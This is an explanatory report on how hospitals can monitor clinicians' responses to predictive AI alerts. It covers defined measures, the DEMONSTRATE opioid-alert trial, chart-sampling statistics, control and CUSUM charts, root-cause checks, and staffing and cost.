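No one knows whether a predictive alert is correct when it appears, so a standard that depends on the outcome delays the results, by three months or more for the opioid alert. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found this delay in practice in a study of four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. Slow documentation delayed outcome-based monitoring, while missing inputs and late data gave earlier warning of trouble.

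Predictive alerts are also less stable than rule-based ones. A rule usually changes only when someone edits it, but a new version of a model may flag different patients under the same alert title. Kopanitsa's four systems did not maintain their original performance even though nobody had changed the models or their thresholds, and calibration often worsened first. A nurse who had learned what a score of 70 usually meant could therefore start misreading it without changing how she worked.

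### Eight measures

The scheme below follows an alert from the model to the clinician's understanding of it.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Data source | Frequency | Main misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Alerts displayed to someone who can act on them | Alerts the model generated | Model log and audit log | Daily, by software | That a displayed alert was seen |
| Opening (non-interruptive alerts only) | Alerts the intended person opened within the time limit | Alerts displayed | Audit log | Weekly | That an opened alert was read |
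| Time to response | Alerts answered within the time limit | Alerts displayed | Audit log | Weekly | That a prompt response was a sound one |
| Evidence of verification | Alerts for which the clinician viewed relevant results or recorded an examination | Alerts answered | Audit log and chart | Monthly | That no entry means no check |
| Correct alerts dismissed (M) | Correct alerts dismissed | All correct alerts | Chart review | Monthly or quarterly | That every dismissal was the clinician's mistake |
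| False alerts followed (F) | False alerts followed | All false alerts | Chart review | Monthly or quarterly | That the alert caused every unnecessary treatment |
| Partial adherence | Alerts for which the clinician did some but not all of the essential steps | Correct alerts with two or more essential steps | Chart review | Quarterly | That any action means the clinician followed the alert |
| Understanding when asked | Clinicians who can say what the alert predicts and over what period | Clinicians asked | Short interviews soon after an alert | Quarterly, and after any change of wording | That clinicians who find an alert clear have understood it |

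Other writers recommend similar lists. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals monitor alert burden, override patterns, time to action, treatment changes, patient outcomes and equity, but it doesn't define the measures. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues, 2026) calls for each measure to have a stated denominator, time window, data source and audit rules. It also distinguishes between a tool that was technically available and one whose output was shown to a clinician. This distinction is useful even though the framework is untested and two of its four authors work for a company that develops diagnostic software.

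Suppose a model generates 1,000 alerts, the record system displays 900 and clinicians open 630. The opening rate is 70% of displayed alerts but 63% of generated ones. If a network fault later cuts the number displayed to 600 and clinicians open 420, the rate stays at 70% of displayed alerts but falls to 42% of generated ones. A manager who saw only the rate for generated alerts might retrain staff instead of having the network repaired.

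Some problems need attention before the next monthly report. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI in clinical coordination, distinguishes between signals that come from a single event, such as a failed delivery or a missing acknowledgement, and signals that emerge only across many patients. The software would evaluate the first kind as events arrive and the second over rolling periods. A hospital could sensibly do the same, notifying a person at once when a sepsis alert isn't delivered and including the share of alerts opened in its weekly figures.

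All eight measures start from an alert, so a hospital still needs a separate review of patients who deteriorated without one.

### Measures fixed in advance: the DEMONSTRATE trial

Analysts should define these measures before seeing the results, partly because colleagues may disagree about what they are trying to achieve. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (2025), a framework from Stanford Health Care, notes that conflicting definitions of success often coexist in complex organisations.

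DEMONSTRATE is a good example of deciding early what to measure. Its alert went live in 13 primary care clinics in Florida on 8 April 2025. It interrupts a clinician who signs an opioid prescription for a high-risk patient, and recommends naloxone if the patient has had no recent order for it. The researchers specified a numerator, denominator, time frame and data source for each outcome, and published the plan that December, before any results. The measures of alert use fall into three groups.

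| Group | Examples of measures |
|---|---|
| Penetration | Share of high-risk patients with at least one alert; share of clinicians who saw one |
| Adoption | Share of alerts that led to an accepted naloxone order; share in which the clinician chose the order but never signed it |
| Appropriateness | Share of alerts with each override reason; share with a typed comment |

The measure of unsigned orders is especially useful because "Order Naloxone" is the default choice. A clinician in a hurry can accept it with one click and delete the order afterwards, which a count of acceptances would record as a success.

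"Appropriateness" here means whether clinicians found the alert relevant, as judged from their override reasons. It doesn't show whether they were right. If a doctor picks "Patient has naloxone" without asking the patient, the click still counts as evidence that the alert was unnecessary. It also counts as evidence of naloxone access in the trial's main patient outcome, and it blocks the alert for a year. Reviewing a few dozen of these charts, or calling the patients, would show how often that reason is correct.

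A bigger problem with that main outcome is that patients meet it if they have any one of six favourable indicators, and one of these is not having an overdose. Overdoses are rare even among flagged patients, so nearly everyone will meet the outcome whatever their doctor does. The researchers also plan to report the six indicators separately, which should be more informative.

The clinicians' questionnaire asks whether the alert's information was clear. A clinician who misread a high-risk flag as meaning that the patient was misusing opioids could honestly agree. Adding a question about what the alert predicts would test understanding with little extra effort. However, the researchers expect each clinician to see as few as one or two alerts in six months, so many would answer from memory.

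### How rarely these measures are published

*Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of predictive AI tools from 17 specialties. Only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. Six reported how often clinicians used the tool, and 32 gave only technical results such as sensitivity.

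The review is inconsistent on these figures. According to a later passage, one study reported override rates and none reported usage rates. Readers would have to check the individual studies to see which count is right, but reporting was rare by either count.

Four in 50 also overstates the neglect, because in 38 of the studies researchers ran the model on old records, with no clinicians to override anything. Four would be a third of the 12 studies with live use. The range of 12% to 38% is well below the usual figures for medication alerts, but results from a few studies whose researchers chose to publish them can't show that clinicians respond better to predictive alerts.

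Monitoring plans seem nearly as rare as monitoring results. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Hospitals may monitor more than they or their suppliers publish.

### Estimating wrong dismissals from 200 charts

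Suppose a hospital's model generates 10,000 alerts a month and clinicians dismiss 8,000 of them. That is too many to review, so reviewers draw a random sample of 200 dismissed alerts and judge that clinicians were wrong to dismiss 20 of them.

Share wrongly dismissed = 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

Another random sample of 200 would probably give a slightly different percentage. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 15%, calculated by the Wilson method, which suits small percentages. For all 8,000 dismissals, the estimate is roughly 800 wrong dismissals a month, with a plausible range of about 530 to 1,200.

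The precision depends almost entirely on the number of charts reviewed, so 200 charts would give nearly the same interval if clinicians had dismissed 80,000 alerts. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many charts, which makes 200 a reasonable compromise for many hospitals.

The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose alerts that drew complaints or preceded a cardiac arrest, they will find more mistakes, but they can't use the result to estimate the rate for the whole hospital. Those charts are still worth reading, but reviewers should list them and report their results separately.

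The interval also accounts only for sampling error, not for reviewers' mistakes, which matter more when wrong dismissals are uncommon. If reviewers mistakenly judged 5% of sound dismissals to be wrong, those mistakes alone would account for about 9 of the 20. A second reviewer should therefore judge the charts independently, as in the medication studies.

### Why followed alerts need their own sample

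The 10% above is the share of dismissals that were wrong, not M, the share of correct alerts that clinicians dismissed. To calculate M, reviewers also need to know how many correct alerts clinicians followed.

Suppose the reviewers also sample 200 of the 2,000 followed alerts and find that 120 were correct. That is 60%, which suggests that about 1,200 of the alerts followed each month were correct. Assume for simplicity that the 800 wrong dismissals were the only correct alerts that clinicians dismissed.

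| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Followed | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

M is 800 ÷ 2,000, or 40%, and F is 800 ÷ 8,000, or 10%. A dashboard showing only "10% of dismissals wrong" would have made the ward look much safer than it was. Given sampling error in both samples, M is probably between about 30% and 50%.

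M and F depend heavily on the share of followed alerts that were correct, which the sample of dismissals does not show. If 95% of the followed alerts had been correct, M would be about 30% and F about 1%. If only 20% had been correct, M would be 67% and F about 18%.

One random sample of 400 from all the alerts would also work, but it would contain only about 80 followed alerts. The margin of error for the share of followed alerts that were correct would be about 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for a separate sample of 200 followed alerts.

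*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar reason for reviewing agreements when one AI system grades another's output. If reviewers look only at disagreements between the AI grader and clinicians, they miss the cases in which both made the same error. A clinician who follows a false alert has likewise made the same error as the software. The paper also recommends hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewers.

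This example also shows the danger of a common shortcut, using the override rate to estimate the share of alerts that are false. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) compares its own alerts with published medication alerts by assuming that override rates of 49% to 96% closely approximate the share of false alerts. In the table, both figures are exactly 80%, even though clinicians dismissed two in every five correct alerts. The figures match only because clinicians happened to dismiss 800 correct alerts and follow 800 false ones.

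### Comparing roles, shifts and patient groups

A hospital-wide average can hide a serious problem on one shift. If 15% of dismissals happen at night, a random sample of 200 dismissals will contain about 30 from the night shift. If 3 of those 30 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 26%, which is too wide to be much use.

The solution is to stratify, which means drawing a sample of fixed size from each group. Suppose reviewers take 100 dismissals from the night shift and 100 from the day shift, and find that 18 of the night dismissals and 8 of the day dismissals were wrong. Nights account for 15% of all dismissals, so the hospital's overall rate of wrong dismissals is 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 8%, or 9.5%, rather than the 13% that a simple average would give.

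The gap between night and day is 10 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 19. The gap is probably real, but it would be wise to sample a second month before changing the rota. A hospital that compares 20 pairs of groups should expect about one apparent difference at this level by chance, so it should choose a few comparisons in advance.

**Role.** Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest splitting overrides by profession, specialty, ward and seniority. In their example, a senior specialist overrides most alerts and a junior physician accepts most of them. The specialist may have noticed that the alert isn't specific enough, while the junior may need training or may be relying on it too much. Override rates alone don't show which of them is right, so the reviewers need M and F for each group.

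**Shift.** Fewer senior staff usually work at night, so a difference between shifts may be a difference between roles. Comparing junior doctors on night and day shifts helps to separate the two.

**Patient group.** A model may produce more false alerts for some patients, such as those with leukaemia, and clinicians should then dismiss more of that group's alerts. A higher M in one group is more worrying, because it means correct warnings about those patients lead to action less often. Age, sex, ethnicity and language are worth checking if the groups are large enough.

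Comparing more characteristics at once requires more charts. Two roles, two shifts and two patient groups make eight combinations, so 100 charts for each would total 800. Most hospitals will have to compare one characteristic at a time and rotate through them over the year.

### Spotting change with a control chart

Monthly results move up and down by chance, and managers can waste a lot of effort explaining small changes. A control chart plots each month's result with limits that show how much chance variation to expect. For a percentage, the usual limits are:

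Limits = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the baseline share and n is the number of charts reviewed. With a baseline of 10% and 200 charts, the limits are about 3.6% and 16.4%. A month with 30 wrong dismissals (15%) is therefore within the range of chance, but a month with 33 (16.5%) is above the upper limit and warrants investigation. An unusually low result is also worth checking, since the reviewers may have become more lenient.

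This chart is slow to detect a modest but lasting change. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart detects one sooner by adding up small departures from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 20 wrong dismissals per 200 charts and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 28. Each month, the analyst adds the new count to the running total and subtracts 24, the midpoint between 20 and 28. If the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero. The hospital investigates if the total passes 11, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

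| Month | Wrong dismissals in 200 charts | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 |
| 3 | 26 | 5 |
| 4 | 29 | 10 |
| 5 | 28 | 14 |

No single month reaches 33, but the running total passes 11 in month 5. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' risk, so that a month with unusually difficult cases doesn't set off a false signal.

*ClinGuard* would take its baseline from shadow mode and set a new one whenever the model, the policies or the care pathway changed. Shadow mode can provide a baseline for the number of alerts and for the tests that clinicians order anyway, but not for dismissals, because clinicians don't see the alerts. The baseline for dismissals has to come from the first stable months of live use. Setting a new baseline after each update could also make a sudden deterioration look normal. The hospital should first compare results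 just before and just after the update, and reset the chart only if it is satisfied with the new level.

The formula's limits are too narrow for measures that software counts across all 10,000 alerts, because it assumes that responses are independent. One tired nurse may answer 40 alerts in a night. Past variation in the monthly figures is a better basis for these measures' limits.

### From a signal to its cause

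A signal shows that something changed, but not why. The checks below start with those that take little effort and are fairly objective. This order also makes a hospital less likely to blame its staff for a software fault.

| Possible cause | What to check | What to do if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery fault | Share of alerts displayed, delays, who received them | Repair the routing and find patients whose alerts never arrived |
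| Model or data change | Version number, alerts per 100 patients, missing inputs, age of the data | Correct the data, return to the old version or switch the alert off |
| Poor design | Similar errors across wards and roles, override comments, recent changes to the screen | Rewrite the alert or move it to a better point in the work |
| Workload | Whether errors rise with alerts per clinician or with staff shortages | Cut uninformative alerts or add staff |
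| Misreading | What clinicians say the alert means | Explain it, and rewrite it if many people make the same mistake |

For the second check, analysts can run a fixed set of old cases through the model again. If the scores differ, the model or its settings have changed. If the scores are the same, the patients or the incoming data may still have changed, which fixed cases can't reveal. Dolin and colleagues make a related argument for separate statistical tests of whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen.

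Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest an alert budget to help with the fourth check. Before launch, the hospital decides how many alerts per clinician per shift it will accept and what share of them should lead to action. If alerts keep increasing but the actions taken on them do not, the hospital has an agreed reason to adjust or withdraw the alert.

The hospital checks for misreading last because establishing it takes interviews, but it shouldn't assume misreading because the other checks found nothing. Suppose M rises from 25% to 40% across all surgical wards in the month after a model update. The logs show every alert arrived on time. The new version flags more patients on the first day after an operation, and the reviewers find most of these alerts correct. Workload has barely changed. In interviews, 9 of 15 nurses say the score describes the patient's present condition and that they therefore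 dismissed alerts for patients who looked comfortable.

The nurses probably misread the old alerts in the same way, but this mattered less when the model mostly flagged patients who already looked ill. Returning to the old version would hide the misunderstanding again. The better response is to put the time period in the alert's title, explain the change to the nurses and ask a new group the same question a month later.

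Monitoring should not delay protecting patients. If reviewers find a dismissed alert about someone who is still on the ward and may be in danger, they should call the ward before classifying the error. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the alert off, and staff need to know how to work without it.

### Cost and who does the work

Chart review is likely to be the main expense. If two reviewers each spend 10 minutes on each of 400 charts, the monthly sample takes about 133 hours, which is close to a full-time post for one alert. A hospital could instead review 100 dismissed and 100 followed alerts each quarter, in about 67 hours. If reviewers then judged 10% of the dismissals wrong, the confidence interval would be about 6% to 17%, which is precise enough to detect a serious problem but not a small change.

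The software measures cost less to run once someone has built them, but they still need attention every week. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that hospitals may treat monitoring as general IT overhead and so fail to notice whether staff can do it without giving up other work. A dedicated budget and protected hours would show how much money and staff time monitoring takes.

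Many organisations have started from almost nothing. In an interview for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first step was to check each model at least once a year. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, convened leaders from several healthcare organisations to discuss the problem. Its *AI Monitoring* reports that most organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

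Some of those organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. In this scheme, the data scientist would run the samples and charts, the IT professional would investigate alert delivery, and the clinical lead would organise the reviewers and talk to staff. If nurses receive the alert, at least one reviewer should be a nurse. IHI also recommends closer monitoring for riskier tools, so a hospital with little money could begin with the alert that could do the most harm.

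The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is trying to automate more of the work. Its Impact Monitoring Platform for AI in Clinical Care (IMPACC) began with a $5 million gift, according to UCSF's *First Continuous AI-monitoring Platform in Clinical Care*. UCSF plans to replace periodic manual checks of a few measures with continuous, automated monitoring of many, and to refer a problem to people when a measure meets set criteria. Julia Adler-Milstein, who has argued that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable safeguard, leads the project with Sara Murray, UCSF Health's chief health AI officer. UCSF's *Who We Are* describes a team of informaticists, clinicians, data engineers and researchers that most hospitals could not assemble.

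UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains how the team chooses its measures. Staff gather candidate measures from published studies, and a panel rates each from 1 to 9 for importance and feasibility. A measure goes forward if it scores at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. UCSF first tried this method on AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations with patients. It does not appear to have published any results for alerts.

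The method is sensible, but the feasibility score could exclude the measures that matter most. A panel might give "understanding when asked" a 9 for importance but only a 4 for feasibility, because someone has to go to the ward and ask. Opening rates would pass easily. A hospital using this method could keep one or two important measures that are hard to collect, and collect them from a small sample.

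Language models might reduce the cost of chart review, but they are not ready to replace reviewers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a decision-support system for children in which AI graders, giving only a pass or fail, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The graders were also poor at noticing missing information, a serious weakness when checking whether a clinician left something undone. A model could gather the relevant results and notes for each chart, which might save several of the 10 minutes, but reviewers should still be able to open the full record. If a hospital also lets a model decide which charts people read, people should review a random sample of the charts the model passed.
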